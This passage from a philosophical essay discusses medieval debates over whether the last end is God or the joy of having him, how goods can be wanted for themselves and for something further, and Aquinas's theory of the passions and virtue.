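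The same doubt can arise about any love. A father waits at the harbour for his daughter, who has been at sea for a year, and he knows he will be overjoyed to see her. Most people would say he is waiting for her and not for the joy, but explaining why takes some care. Medieval theologians argued for almost two centuries about whether the last end is God or the joy of having him.

### Lovers and hirelings

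In the third book of *On Christian Doctrine*, Augustine defines charity as a movement of the mind towards enjoying God for his own sake, and oneself and one's neighbour for God's sake. Michael Sherwin's *Aquinas, Augustine, and the medieval scholastic crisis concerning charity* (2007) describes a twelfth-century dispute over this definition, in which the anonymous treatise *De caritate* (*On Charity*) replaced "enjoying" with "loving" and called people who seek a reward from God mercenaries.

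Early Christian writers had already compared people who obey God out of fear to slaves, those who obey for a reward to hired men, and those who obey out of love to sons. Sherwin returned to the subject in *Mercenary Love* (2025), where he credits Aquinas with a solution.

Augustine thought of enjoying as a kind of love, but one that also involves rest and delight, and in *On the Trinity* he made it depend on actually having the thing. Someone who is moving towards enjoying God therefore wants to be with God and expects to be glad of it, but a person can move towards loving God without either. Once *De caritate* had replaced "enjoying" with "loving" in the definition of charity, charity no longer included a wish for union with God, and anyone who had that wish seemed to want a reward for loving him. The new definition also explains little, since it amounts to saying that love is a movement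 towards loving.

The treatise's opponents took charity to be a desire to have God. Their view keeps the wish for union, but it too has problems. A desire to have something ends when one gets it, whereas Paul says that charity never ends. A miser also desires to have his gold, so desiring to have God does not by itself show that someone loves God for God's sake. Augustine's sentence included both the enjoyment and the words "for his own sake", and each side stressed one more than the other.

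Peter Abelard, the most famous teacher in France at the time, held a view close to that of *De caritate*. In his commentary on Paul's letter to the Romans, he argued that people should love God because God deserves it, whatever God gives them. He compared this to a father's love for a son from whom he has nothing to gain.

Hugh of Saint Victor, who taught at an abbey in Paris and died in 1141, thought that such people did not understand their own words. In *On the Sacraments of the Christian Faith*, he imagines them saying that they love and serve God but seek no reward, not even God himself, for fear of becoming hirelings. Hugh replies that to love someone is to want to have him. He says he would not want even a human being to love him in their way, without caring about him. A hireling wants something other than his master, so on Hugh's view a man who wants only God loves him freely.

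Hugh is right that wanting to be with someone is part of loving them, not a payment for it. If the father told his daughter that he loved her but did not mind whether she came home, she would have reason to doubt him. But someone can want only a certain person and still not want that person's good. The young Augustine wanted only his friend at Thagaste, yet he wanted him mostly for Augustine's own sake. Hugh's answer therefore shows that the lover is not a hireling, but it does not rule out possessiveness.

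### The thing and the having of it

Aquinas took up the question about a century after Hugh, in the part of his *Summa Theologiae* on happiness. He borrows Aristotle's distinction between two senses of "end", which can mean either the thing sought or getting or having it. A miser's end is money in the first sense and the possession of money in the second. Aquinas applies the same distinction to a falling stone, which tends towards a lower place and also towards being in that place.

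Aquinas then applies the distinction to the last end. In the first sense, the last end is God, who is uncreated. In the second sense, it is the attainment of God, which is created because it happens in a human being and begins at some point. He calls this attainment "happiness," so he can say that happiness belongs to the soul, while the thing that makes the soul happy is outside it.

This might seem to give people two last ends, God and their own happiness, and raise the question of which they want for the sake of the other. Aquinas answers a version of this worry in *Whether enjoyment is only of the last end*, an article of the same work. The objection is that people can enjoy their own enjoyment, just as they can love loving. Their enjoyment is not God, so they can enjoy something other than the last end. Aquinas replies that God and the enjoyment of God are one end, considered either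 in itself or in relation to the person who reaches it. A person enjoys God and enjoys his enjoyment of God by the same act.

If Aquinas is right, God cannot be a means to having God, because a means must differ from the end it leads to, as medicine differs from health. Likewise, the father doesn't want his daughter as a means to having her home.

However, the distinction applies to bad loves as well as good ones, as Aquinas's example of a miser shows. The miser does not want money as a means to possessing money either, yet his love of it is selfish because he wants it all for himself. The distinction also does not settle what to say about joy, if joy is more than having the thing. Aquinas discusses that question separately.

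### Joy as a result

Aquinas thinks nobody can be happy without delight, but happiness does not consist in delight. He calls delight a "proper accident" of happiness, meaning a feature that always accompanies something without being part of what it is. His example is the ability to laugh, which all human beings have, although it is not what makes them human. People feel delight because they have some good, hope for it, or at least remember it.

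Aristotle said it is absurd to ask someone why he wants to be pleased. Everyone wants pleasure, and nobody seems to want it for any further purpose, so an opponent could argue that it is a last end. Aquinas answers that wanting delight "for" something has two meanings. If "for" refers to a purpose, people do want delight for itself. But if it refers to what makes delight attractive, they want delight for the good in which they delight, because delight is the will's rest in that good. He compares this to the stone, whose weight both carries it down and keeps it there.

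The answer fits the father well. He would be puzzled if someone asked what he hoped to gain from being glad, because he does not want the gladness for a further purpose. But he can say what he will be glad about, and every part of his explanation would involve his daughter.

Aquinas thinks happiness consists in the vision of God, and he also asks whether that vision or delight ranks higher. He notes that Aristotle raised a similar question and left it unsolved. Aquinas puts the vision first because he thinks the will rests in an activity because the activity is good, and does not seek something good merely in order to rest. Otherwise, he argues, an act of the will would itself be the end, which he thinks impossible. A person has to see something else before he can notice his own seeing, and in the same way he has to want something else before he can want his own act of willing.

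This argument shows that nobody could want only his own wanting, but it doesn't show that nobody can aim at delight. A man who bets on a horse because he likes the horse may discover that he loves the excitement, and afterwards bet on cards or dice to feel it again. Aquinas leaves room for people who aim at delight when he says that the intemperate man's end is to enjoy something pleasurable. He also says that animals act for the sake of delight, because their senses show them only particular pleasant goods. In his account, God attached pleasure to eating and mating so that animals would eat and mate.

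For Aquinas, someone with charity does not love like the gambler. He wants God, and "it is for charity a consequence that it delights in the good gained". The difference between the two kinds of love shows when something else offers the same joy. The gambler loses nothing he cares about if he changes from horses to cards. If his daughter had drowned, the father would refuse a drug that made him feel exactly as though she had come home. Even if he refuses only because the thought of the drug upsets him now, as a sceptic might say, it upsets him only because he already cares about her for some reason other than the feeling.

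### For whose sake?

The father passes this test, but so might a possessive father who wants his real daughter at home for his own comfort. Another distinction from Aquinas covers the possessive father. *Whether love is properly divided* starts from Aristotle's remark that to love is to wish good to someone. Every such wish involves a good and a person who is to have it. Aquinas calls love for the good "love of concupiscence", or love of desire, and love for the person "love of friendship". A man who likes wine loves it with love of desire, because he wants its sweetness for himself and does not wish the wine well.

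Aquinas holds that we love a person simply and for himself when we love him with love of friendship. When we love something with love of desire, we love it for the sake of something else, because we want it to be someone's good. We can love a person in either way. Aquinas says that friendships based on usefulness or pleasure fall short of true friendship because, although the friends wish each other some good, they refer this good to their own profit or pleasure.

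This makes the problem about God more serious. If a man wants God as his own happiness, God is the good he wants and he is the person he wants it for. He seems to love God as he loves wine, and to love only himself as a friend. Aquinas considers nearly the same objection when he asks where happiness lies. The objector says that a man wants every good for himself, so he must love himself more than any of those goods. Aquinas answers that a man loves happiness as the good he desires and himself as the one he desires it for, and that these are different kinds of love. He leaves the question of whether a man can love anyone more than himself with love of friendship for his discussion of charity.

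Aquinas says that a man can and ought to love God in that way. Wanting to enjoy God is love of desire. But a person with charity loves God still more with love of friendship, because the good in God is greater than the share of it that anyone gets by enjoying him. Aquinas also distinguishes joy in God's goodness itself from joy in one's own share of it. He considers the first better and attributes it mainly to charity, and the second to hope. In the same way, the father may be glad that his daughter is thriving in a foreign port, even if she has decided to stay there and he will never see her again.

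This is a better reply to Nygren than the distinction between the thing and the having of it. If a man is glad that God is good, and would be glad of it even apart from his own share, he is not treating God as a source of joy for himself. It may be hard to say what it means to wish God well, since God lacks nothing. Aquinas has to say that it consists mostly in being glad of the good God already has. That makes friendship with God rather one-sided compared with ordinary friendship, in which people can help each other, but it is still different from loving wine.

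### Advantage and justice

Aquinas nevertheless held that people want everything they want for the sake of their last end, and that they all want happiness, although they look for it in different things. In his discussion of charity, he even says that a person would have no reason to love God if, impossibly, God were not that person's good.

Duns Scotus considered a very similar case and reached the opposite conclusion. He imagines a supreme object to which the human will is not directed as its end. This too is impossible, but if there were such an object, the will would still rest in it. He concludes that God's being our end is not what makes him fit for us to enjoy. Being our end accompanies God's goodness, and is only a relation we form in thinking about God and ourselves. On this view, a person should love God because God is supremely good, whether or not God also fulfils that person.

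Scotus could say this because he thought people have a motive besides the wish for happiness. He found the idea in Anselm (d. 1109), archbishop of Canterbury. In *On the Fall of the Devil*, Anselm imagines that God is creating an angel in stages and has so far given it only a will to be happy. Such an angel could not help wanting to be as happy as possible, and Anselm thinks it would be neither just nor unjust. To be either, it also needs an inclination to justice, which can restrain its desire for happiness. The devil had both inclinations and went wrong by pursuing his advantage at the expense of justice.

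Dowd writes in *And Thy Neighbor as Thyself* that Anselm's two inclinations correspond roughly to self-interest and moral motivation, and that Scotus kept the terms but changed the account. Hare (2010) argues in *Scotus on Morality and Nature* that Scotus traces every act of the will to one inclination or the other. Hare also sees Augustine's rule that people should enjoy God, not use him, as background to Anselm's theory.

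For Scotus, the inclination to advantage leads people to want things only in relation to themselves, while the inclination to justice allows them to want a good that is not for them. He considers the inclination to justice nobler and connects it with freedom. A being with only the inclination to advantage would want its own good as intensely as it could, as a hungry animal wants food. Human beings can restrain that desire and love a thing for what it is. Scotus describes this love as closer to giving than to taking. He expects that people will usually still want to be happy, and he doesn't tell them to stop.

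Most scholars have thought that the inclination to justice leads people to value things for their own worth. Thomas Williams, in *How Scotus Separates Morality from Happiness* (1995), rejects this view and takes the inclination to be one to follow the moral law. On his reading, it gives people a reason to love God above everything, and that reason comes from their obligations, not their happiness. A person might then love God out of duty, which would still not be using God to get joy, though it sounds less like friendship than the usual interpretation does.

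Scotus also differs from Aquinas about people who love the wrong things. For Aquinas, a man who makes money his last end is still looking for happiness but is mistaken about where to find it. Scotus agrees that this can happen, but he thinks a person can also set up a last end by choice. The will can refer a thing to something further or decline to, so a man can want money for its own sake by not referring it to anything else. He need not be deceived into thinking that money is the highest good. This seems true to Augustine's experience in Milan, where he knew that his way of life was not the best and went on with it. But it doesn't explain why anyone would make such a choice. Aquinas's miser is easier to understand because he thinks that money will make him happy.

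### Which answers keep God from becoming a means?

Aquinas and Scotus disagree about the impossible case, but this does not prove that Aquinas made God a means to happiness. When he says that a man loves God because God is his good, he may be explaining how the man comes to love God, not what he hopes to get. The father loves this girl and not her shipmate because she is his daughter, and otherwise he would probably never have thought about her. It does not follow that he loves her for the sake of having a daughter. Aquinas also thinks that a creature belongs to God somewhat as a part belongs to a whole, and he notes that a hand will naturally take a blow to protect the body. The hand does this because it is part of the body, but it gains nothing from the blow.

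Scotus gives the firmer guarantee that the last end is loved for itself, since a love that would survive the loss of every benefit cannot be a love of the benefit. But he must then explain why a creature would come to rest in something unconnected with its own good. The thing's supreme goodness isn't enough to explain this, because a person can admit that something is excellent and remain unmoved by it. Scotus can answer that the inclination to justice moves them, but then he has given people a natural tendency to love what is good in itself. Satisfying this tendency may be part of their happiness, and Aquinas would probably have said that it is the best part.

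If so, the two men are closer than their answers to the impossible case suggest. Both think that a person can love God for God's sake and be happy doing so, and neither asks him to give up the wish for union, whereas *De caritate* seems to ask for this. Aquinas needs the love of friendship to show this kind of love is possible, because a miser can also treat a thing and having it as one end. The father at the harbour does not have to choose between his daughter and his joy, as long as he would still wish her well if her ship sailed past.

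## Can a good be wanted both for itself and for something further?

The father at the harbour loves his daughter for her own sake. Augustine would tell him to love her for God's sake as well, and it is not obvious that he can do both. If he cannot, every good is either the last end or a mere means to it, and it is wrong to want anything but the last end for itself. The father would then be wrong to love his daughter as he does, as would a scholar who loves geometry simply because it is beautiful.

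If the father can do both, Augustine's model is much less strict, because people may have intermediate ends, which they want both for their own sake and for the sake of something further. They go wrong only when they treat one of these as the last end.

Medieval students met the question in the *Sentences*, a theology textbook by the twelfth-century Italian Peter Lombard. Kitanov explains in *Beatific Enjoyment in Medieval Scholastic Debates* (2014) that Lombard started a long debate about the enjoyment of God by opening the book with it. Lombard's summary of Augustine leaves little room for wanting a good both for itself and for something further. According to the summary, which Lukács (2024) quotes in *Robert Halifax OFM on the Middle Act of the Will*, using a thing means directing it toward obtaining what one ought to enjoy, and any other use is abuse.

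### Fruit and medicine

Aquinas takes up the question in *Whether enjoyment is only of the last end*, where he also argues that God and the enjoyment of God are one end. He starts from the Latin word for enjoyment, *fruitio*, related to *fructus*, "fruit". Fruit is the final thing people look for from a tree, and it tastes sweet. So a person enjoys a thing in the proper sense if it is his last end and his will rests in it with delight.

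The last end meets both conditions, because a person refers it to nothing else. A patient does not enjoy bitter medicine at all, because it meets neither condition: he finds nothing pleasant in it and drinks it only to get well. Other goods are delightful and complete one series of efforts, but people then refer them to something further. Aquinas calls such a good fruit "in a certain manner", but says that nobody properly enjoys it.

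Suppose a student learns Greek verbs only in order to read Homer. He loves reading Homer for its own sake, and it is the goal of all his exercises. But he also hopes that it will make him a better poet.

Aquinas compares such a good to a point along a movement. Each point is the end of the stretch behind it and the beginning of the stretch ahead, but it is an actual end only if the movement stops there. The student has reached something when he finishes the *Iliad*, yet his will is not completely at rest while he still seeks something more. This explains how he can delight in a thing without making it his last end, but not how he can want it for itself, since nobody wants to reach the halfway mark of a road for its own sake. A village on the way would be a better comparison, because a traveller might want to see it even if the road went no further.

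Aquinas applies the comparison to Paul's hope of enjoying Philemon in the Lord, and says that Paul enjoyed his friend as a *medium* and not as a terminus. The English version uses "means" for *medium*, but the Latin word can also mean "midpoint", which suits the comparison better.

In the same question of the *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas adds that people enjoy whatever they have chosen as their last end, so a miser does enjoy his gold. He also says that a will may fail to rest either because the thing is not the last end or because the person does not have it yet. A traveller who longs for home already enjoys it in the proper sense, but imperfectly, because he has it only in intention. If he delights in an inn but means to leave in the morning, he does not properly enjoy it, even though he has it, because it is not his last end.

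### Wanting virtue in both ways

Later in the *Summa*, Aquinas discusses the "fruits of the Spirit", Paul's list of charity, joy, peace and similar things, and adds a pleasant medicine to the example of the bitter one. He says that a person can delight in a thing "for its own sake" either because it is his purpose or because a quality in it pleases him. A sick man delights in health in the first sense and in a pleasant medicine in the second, because it tastes good. He delights in a bitter medicine only for the sake of health. Aquinas thinks that a good man delights in virtuous deeds somewhat as the patient delights in the pleasant medicine, because he finds them good in themselves although they are not his final purpose.

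This comparison makes virtue look less important than Aquinas thought it was, since a patient stops taking even a pleasant medicine once he is well. Aquinas puts the point more strongly when he discusses what is honourable. There he follows Aristotle, who said that people want happiness only for itself, but want some other things both for themselves and for the sake of happiness. Aquinas counts the virtues among these. They have some goodness of their own, which would make them worth wanting even if they brought us nothing more, and they also lead to a more perfect good. John Stuart Mill later gave virtue a similar double role for different reasons.

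On this account, a person can want a good both for itself and for something further. The account also suggests a test, which is whether he would still want the good without the further thing. If the student would go on reading Homer after giving up poetry, he wants to read Homer for its own sake as well as for the poetry. Virtue could be wanted for its own sake even if it owed all its goodness to God, because, as Korsgaard pointed out, a thing that gets its goodness from something else need not be a mere means.

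Aquinas may seem to take this back when he argues, in the first question on happiness in the *Summa Theologiae*, that people necessarily want everything for the sake of their last end. His first reason is that people want things because they see them as good, and anything they do not see as their complete good they must want as tending towards that good, as a beginning tends towards its completion. His second is that the last end moves the will as a first mover moves everything else, so no other good would attract anyone without it.

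One objection is that scientists seek knowledge for its own sake. Aquinas replies that knowledge is a good for the scientist and part of his complete good. He says much the same of people who joke for fun. They have no purpose outside themselves, but they want the pleasure or rest, which is good for them.

This reply works because wanting something as part of a whole is different from wanting it as a tool. A singer sings the second verse for the sake of the song, but the verse is part of the song, not a device for producing it. The reply suits knowledge well, since Aquinas thinks happiness consists in seeing God, which is a kind of knowing. It suits courage less well, because there will be no dangers to face in heaven. For courage he has to rely on his other idea, that a lesser good can begin something that a greater good completes.

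### What it takes to refer something

People could hardly follow the rule of referring everything to God if it meant thinking of him every time. Aquinas considers the objection that whoever directs a thing to an end thinks of that end, and people do not always think of their last end. He answers that they need not, just as a traveller need not think of his destination at every step. The force (*virtus*) of a person's first intention remains in whatever that person goes on to want because of it.

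In his disputed question *On Charity*, Aquinas describes three ways of referring things to God. A person refers a thing *actually* if he has the end in mind at the time, like a man who thinks of God as he gives to a beggar. He refers it *virtually* if an earlier intention still directs what he does, though he isn't thinking of the end. Aquinas's example is a doctor who gathers herbs to make a potion. He may not be thinking about health, but he is still gathering the herbs for the sake of health. A person refers things *habitually* if he has a settled love of the end, whatever he is doing, even sleeping. Aquinas thinks that nobody can refer everything to God *actually* in this life, but that everyone is bound to do so *virtually*.

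Virtual reference allows for intermediate ends in ordinary life. A believer can spend an afternoon on geometry, thinking only about triangles and loving them for their own sake, and still refer the afternoon to God.

A good intention at the start is not enough, however. The doctor's purpose affects which herbs he picks, and if he began to choose the prettiest flowers, he would no longer be choosing for the sake of health. A change of purpose is harder to notice when the action looks the same. First Things' *Ockhamist Modernity*, which discusses Thomas Osborne's book on medieval theories of action, describes a man who sets out for church to worship God but on the way starts to care more about being seen going there. He walks exactly as he did before, but on Osborne's reading of Aquinas he is now performing a new outward act, because a different act of will moves his legs, and his original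 piety does not extend to it.

Aquinas uses habitual reference to explain minor sins. A man who loves God may still be too fond of some temporal good, for instance by taking a third helping at dinner. Aquinas says such a man uses the temporal good and does not enjoy it, since he refers it to God habitually, though not actually. On this view, a man has not made food his last end as long as he would refuse to give up God for it. Aquinas is far more lenient here than Augustine, who worried about eating slightly more than his health required.

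That seems right about the man, but it stretches the word "refer". The third helping does not bring him closer to God, and he would probably admit it. It would be more accurate to say he is on his way to God in spite of it.

### Neither enjoying nor using

Aquinas holds that a person loves an intermediate end both for itself and for something further. From the late thirteenth century, other theologians, mostly Franciscans, described a love that is neither enjoying nor using, which they called a middle act of the will. Lukács follows the scholar Kimberly Georgedes in thinking that Duns Scotus may have been the first to propose it.

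Scotus agreed with Augustine that people ought to enjoy only the last end. But he said the mind can present something to the will simply as good, without specifying whether it is good for its own sake or for something else. The will can then want it in the same unqualified way, and need not be at fault. The will can also direct the mind to find out what kind of good this is and how one should want it. For example, a boy who hears a flute for the first time may want to hear more without asking whether music is his highest good or a means to it.

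People often want things before they have ranked them, but what Duns Scotus describes may be only a stage, which ends once the boy has made up his mind about music. Scotus also allows a looser sense of "enjoy". Augustine said in question 30 that people should enjoy invisible goods, in the plural, and Scotus suggests that "enjoying" there may mean loving what is honourable rather than what is useful or pleasant.

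Another remark by Duns Scotus is more helpful for lasting loves. When he asks whether animals enjoy, he says that an animal clings to its food without referring it to anything, because it cannot refer. But it does not value the food as something that nobody could refer further. Failing to refer a thing therefore differs from holding that there is nothing further to refer it to.

Peter Auriol, another Franciscan and a younger contemporary of Scotus, draws a similar distinction for human beings. He says that people sometimes love knowledge or virtue for its own sake without actually referring it to God, so they aren't using it. They aren't enjoying it either, because they don't think referring it to God is impossible and haven't decided against it. Auriol concludes that they neither sin nor earn merit, and that their love could still become either use or enjoyment.

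This moves the fault from not referring a thing to God to refusing to refer it. In Auriol's view, a mathematician who has never connected her work with God does nothing wrong unless she has decided that mathematics is enough. Scotus compares someone who does settle for a created good to a man lying on the deck of a moving ship, who is at rest in relation to the ship but still moving with it. However firmly the will rests in a created good, that good cannot give it the complete rest it wants. Scotus says that such a person really does enjoy something, though in a disordered way. But he generally enjoys himself and not the created good, because he loves that good only with love of desire, as something he wants for himself.

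William of Ockham, an English Franciscan who died in 1347, held that a person can love a thing for its own sake without taking it as the highest good, and that even God can be loved this way. According to Lukács, he denied that anyone can prove by reason that God is the last end of human life. A philosopher without faith might therefore be convinced that a first being exists, and love it, without knowing that he could find his happiness in it. Ockham says that such a philosopher neither enjoys nor uses God. On this view, a person enjoys God only by loving him above everything else as well as for his own sake.

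The Franciscan Robert Halifax, who lectured in England in the 1330s, devoted a question to the middle act and rejected it. He first listed six arguments in its favour, two of which use examples. In one, a man gives alms out of natural pity, without referring his gift to God or to anything else. In the other, someone has a vision and cannot tell whether he is seeing God or a creature, so he does not know whether to love it for its own sake.

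Halifax replied with arguments from Anselm and Aristotle. Anselm had taught that the will always moves towards either advantage or justice, and Halifax thought that every such movement is using or enjoying. He took from Aristotle the principle that the will always acts for a goal. So whatever people want, they want for its own sake or for the sake of something else. Halifax concluded that the man who gives alms is using and that the man with the vision is enjoying.

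His principle may well be true, but it does not prove his conclusion. Wanting a thing for its own sake is the same as enjoying it only if one also takes it as the last end, and his opponents denied that people always do. It is also unclear what the first man is using his alms for. If he gives the money so that the beggar can eat, and has no further reason for wanting this, he still seems to want something that he neither uses nor, in the full sense, enjoys.

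The strict rule still had defenders after decades of debate about the middle act. In a work published in 1344, Thomas Bradwardine writes against people "unskilled in the art of loving", who he says do not know that they should love God for his own sake and everything else for God's. McGrade (1987) cites the passage in *Enjoyment at Oxford after Ockham*.

### Virtue without God

The choice between these views matters most for people who love virtue and give no thought to God. Augustine's harshest judgment of them is in book 19 of *The City of God*, where he says that virtues sought only for their own sake are vices. He knows that some philosophers consider them genuine, but he thinks such virtues are swollen with pride. He argues that just as what gives the body life is above the body, what gives a human being a happy life is above human beings.

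Augustine condemns people who want virtue *only* for itself, so his criticism would not apply to someone who wants it both for itself and for God's sake, as Aquinas recommends. The charge of pride is also doubtful, because a person can care about justice without caring much about being just. A judge who frees an innocent man, for example, may be thinking only of the prisoner. Augustine could reply that the judge is proud if he believes his own goodness is enough to make him happy, but not everyone who loves justice believes this.

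Some ten years earlier, in book 5, Augustine had been kinder to the ancient Romans. He asks why God let them win such a great empire, and answers that their love of glory held their other vices in check and led them to despise money and risk their lives. He mentions Cincinnatus, who left his plough to command the army and went back to his few acres after the victory, and Fabricius, who turned down a foreign king's enormous bribe. Augustine calls the love of praise a vice, but says that people whose love of praise restrains worse desires are less base, though not yet holy. He says that God gave the Romans the earthly glory they wanted, and that their example should also keep Christians humble, because the Romans did all this for an earthly city.

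Augustine complains that the Romans directed their virtue to the wrong end. They built the temples of Virtue and Honour side by side, and he infers that even good Romans sought virtue for the sake of honour. Cato, a statesman famous for his integrity, held that honour should follow virtue. Augustine prefers this view and judges that Cato came closer to true virtue than Julius Caesar did. But he adds that no virtue is true unless it aims at the highest human good.

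He also borrows a picture that philosophers used to shame the Epicureans, who valued virtue for the pleasure it brings. In it, Pleasure sits on a throne like a spoiled queen, and the virtues wait on her as servants. Prudence must find out how Pleasure can reign safely, and Justice must do favours to win the friends she needs. Augustine says the picture would be no more respectable with Glory on the throne. He does not exempt the man who scorns other people's opinions and is pleased with his own wisdom. That man's virtue, if he has any, still serves human praise, because he is himself a human being.

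In book 5 Augustine already denies that the Romans had true virtue, but he thinks the kind they had was useful to their city and better than none. Aquinas says both things more clearly. In his treatment of charity he asks whether anyone can have true virtue without it. Virtue aims at some good, which may be the last end or something nearer. Only virtue that aims at the last end is true without qualification, and nobody has that without charity. But a nearer good is real if a person *can* refer it to the last end, and only apparent if it leads him away from that end.

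Aquinas says that a miser who works out clever ways to make money, or crosses the sea to escape poverty, has only counterfeit prudence and courage, because he aims at an apparent good. Someone who is brave for the sake of his country's welfare has true virtue, because that good is real, but his virtue is imperfect unless he also refers that good to God. Aquinas considers the country's welfare worth pursuing whether or not the man does so. This is close to Auriol's idea that a love not referred to God may still be open to being referred to him, though Aquinas does not speak of a middle act.

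On this view, Cincinnatus had true though imperfect virtue if he fought to save Rome. If he fought for honour he had none, since Aquinas says in the *Summa Theologiae* that people who work for honour show ambition, not virtue. Augustine would agree about ambition, but he would not accept that a pagan's love of his country could be a true virtue, even an imperfect one.

Aquinas's own premises give Augustine some support. Aquinas holds that everyone has a single last end and wants everything else for its sake. The brave pagan must therefore either make his country his last end or want its welfare for the sake of some other end. If he does not love God, he seems bound to have the wrong last end, and everything he does will serve it.

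Aquinas can reply that people may want a last end without having settled what it is. He says that all people want their complete good but look for it in different things. A pagan soldier may want his country's welfare as part of a complete good that he has never clearly identified. In that case, he has not made his country his last end, and he need not be proud of his courage either.

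## How does Aquinas make virtue a matter of rightly ordered passion?

For Aquinas, virtue is a settled disposition to feel well as well as to act well, so a brave man's fear and daring must follow his reason. A soldier defending his city has a good purpose, but he is not fully brave if he is sick with fear and holds his place only by a great effort, or if he enjoys the killing.

Augustine said that people's emotions are good if their love is good, but he did not explain in much detail how good love shapes feelings that arise before a person has time to think. Aquinas, who could draw on Aristotle's psychology, wrote twenty-seven questions on the passions for his *Summa Theologiae*. Miner (2024), in his *Introduction* to a translation of these questions, says they fill about a quarter of their part of the *Summa*. He considers them new because earlier writers, including Aristotle, had discussed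 the passions only piecemeal.

### Sensory appetite and will

Aquinas thinks that human beings want things in two ways, one of which they share with other animals. A dog that smells meat wants it, and a sheep that sees a wolf is afraid. Aquinas calls the power behind such reactions the sensory appetite. It responds to particular things that an animal perceives or imagines as pleasant or painful, useful or dangerous. The other power is the will, which responds to what a person understands to be good, including things the senses can't perceive, such as justice.

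For Aquinas, a passion is a movement of the sensory appetite that always involves a change in the body. His example, in New Advent's *Question 22. The subject of the soul's passions*, is the old definition of anger as "a kindling of the blood about the heart", though the physiology is out of date. He believes that the will has no bodily organ and therefore no passions. God and the angels love and rejoice by simple acts of will, without any bodily change. Human beings can rejoice through the will and through passion at the same time. When a court acquits her son, a mother is glad that it has done justice, and her knees may also give way.

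### The eleven passions

In *Question 23. The Differences among the Passions*, Aquinas derives his list of the passions by comparing a good thing to something that attracts a body. The attracting thing gives the body a tendency to move towards it, then makes it move, and then lets it rest when it arrives. A good thing affects the appetite in the same way. Love is the tendency, desire is the movement, and joy or pleasure is the rest. Something bad repels the appetite, and so causes hatred, aversion and sadness. These six passions belong to what Aquinas calls the concupiscible power, which deals with things simply as pleasant or painful.

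Some goods are hard to get, however, and some evils are hard to escape. Aquinas assigns these to a second power, the irascible, which animals need to overcome obstacles. A difficult good attracts because it is good and repels because it is difficult, so it may cause hope or despair. When an evil threatens, an animal that shrinks back feels fear, and one that advances to overcome it feels daring. Once the evil has arrived, the animal may give in and feel only sadness, or feel anger and fight back. Anger is the only passion without an opposite, because a good that one already has is no longer difficult and causes only joy.

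| | Something good | Something bad |
|---|---|---|
| First response | love | hatred |
| Not yet present | desire | aversion |
| Present | joy | sadness |
| Difficult and not yet present | hope, despair | fear, daring |
| Difficult and present | (none) | anger |

Modern researchers have not agreed on a better list. Miner notes that Paul Griffiths counts six basic emotions and Jaak Panksepp counts seven, and that their lists only partly overlap. Aquinas's account of virtue depends on the place he gives to love, not on there being exactly eleven passions.

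In CCEL's *Whether any other passion of the soul is a cause of love*, Aquinas argues that every other passion presupposes some love. All of them involve moving towards something or resting in it, and nobody does either unless the thing suits him in some way, and love is this sense of fit. Aquinas grants that desire for one thing can cause love of another, as when a man loves his paymaster because he desires money, but the man desired money because he already loved it.

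Aquinas credits Augustine with the idea that the passions come from love. Miner points out that Augustine first reduces all the passions to acts of will and then treats them all as forms of love. Aquinas disagrees, holding that love is fear or joy only in the sense that it causes them. This distinction matters because if fear were a kind of love, anyone who loved rightly would also fear rightly, whereas a loving father can panic over his daughter's harmless cold.

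### Reason as the ruler of free citizens

A frightened sheep runs from a wolf at once, but Aquinas says that a man who is just as frightened does not run until his will consents. In *Whether the irascible and concupiscible appetites obey reason*, he adds that reason can affect the fear itself. Other animals judge by instinct whether a thing is dangerous, while human beings judge particular cases with a power called the "particular reason", which their general beliefs can guide. For example, a man who is furious with a clerk may remind himself that clerks do not make the rules. He then sees this clerk as someone following orders, and his anger eases. Aquinas says that anyone can confirm this from experience.

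But the appetite also responds directly to what people see and imagine. A man can know that a rich dish will make him ill and still want it as long as he smells it. Aquinas therefore follows Aristotle's *Politics* in saying that reason rules the passions as a statesman rules free citizens, who have something of their own and can oppose him. A healthy hand, by contrast, obeys reason as a slave obeys a master, with no right to resist.

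Aquinas uses this comparison against Socrates in question 58, *The difference between moral and intellectual virtues*. Socrates held that virtue is knowledge and that people do wrong only from ignorance. Aquinas says this would be true if the appetite obeyed reason as a hand does, because good judgment would then be enough for good conduct. He cites Augustine's remark that people sometimes understand what is right while their desire follows slowly or not at all, as Augustine's own had in Milan. Aquinas still thinks Socrates was partly right, because a person does not do wrong while he is actually using what he knows. But a passion can stop him from using it in a particular choice.

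Since the appetite can resist reason, it needs virtues of its own. In *Whether the irascible and concupiscible powers are the subject of virtue*, Aquinas considers an objection based on Augustine, who said that he deserves the credit when his coachman drives well on his orders. The objection likewise attributes well-behaved passions to reason. Aquinas accepts this argument for the body, but not for the passions, which have movements of their own. When one power acts through another, both must be in good condition, just as a craftsman needs good tools as well as skill. He therefore places temperance in the concupiscible power and courage in the irascible, and describes such virtues as "a certain habitual conformity of these powers to reason".

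Good feelings also need good judgment. Aquinas compares someone with a strong natural inclination to do good, but without prudence, to a blind horse, which falls harder the faster it runs. Prudence in turn depends on good feelings, because a man overcome by a desire sees its object as good, whatever he believes in general. A virtuous man judges well partly because of what he has come to love. *Treatise on Virtue*, a set of notes on these questions, concludes that people with disordered wills cannot generally be expected to see the facts of a situation as others do. A greedy executor, for instance, might honestly fail to notice that he is favouring himself.

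### Passion before and after judgment

In question 24, *Good and evil in the passions of the soul*, Aquinas says that the passions are morally neutral in themselves, since other animals have them too. They become good or bad when they are voluntary, that is, when the will commands them or fails to check them. A few are good or bad in kind because of their objects. Envy, for example, is bad in kind because it is sorrow at someone else's good.

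Aquinas holds that passion's effect on virtue depends on when the passion comes. He is answering the objection that passion clouds the mind and so cannot be part of virtue. The Roman historian Sallust, for example, advised people who are deliberating to put aside hatred, anger, friendship and pity. Aquinas accepts that a passion that comes before judgment obscures it, and so makes the act less good. A man who gives all his money to the first beggar who weeps in front of him may have nothing left for a quieter one who is starving. Aquinas says it is more praiseworthy to help someone because one judges it right than from the mere passion of pity.

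A passion that follows judgment can add to the goodness of an act in two ways. Sometimes the will wants a thing so strongly that the feelings follow, and the passion is then a sign of how good the will is. At other times a person chooses to feel something in order to act more readily. A timid tenant might decide that she ought to speak out against her landlord, then think about what he did to her neighbours until she is angry enough to do it. Aquinas says that a passion chosen in this way makes the act itself better. He applies the same reasoning to wrongdoing, so a man who hits someone in a sudden rage is less guilty than one who works himself up to it.

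Aquinas may be too suspicious of feelings that arise before deliberation. Suppose a guard's superiors have convinced him that certain prisoners deserve no water. He sees them suffering and, out of pity, brings them some before he has thought about it. If he had deliberated, he would have left them thirsty. Aquinas could say that the guard's pity agrees with sound reason, though not with the guard's own reasoning. But then the timing of a passion matters less than whether it responds to something real.

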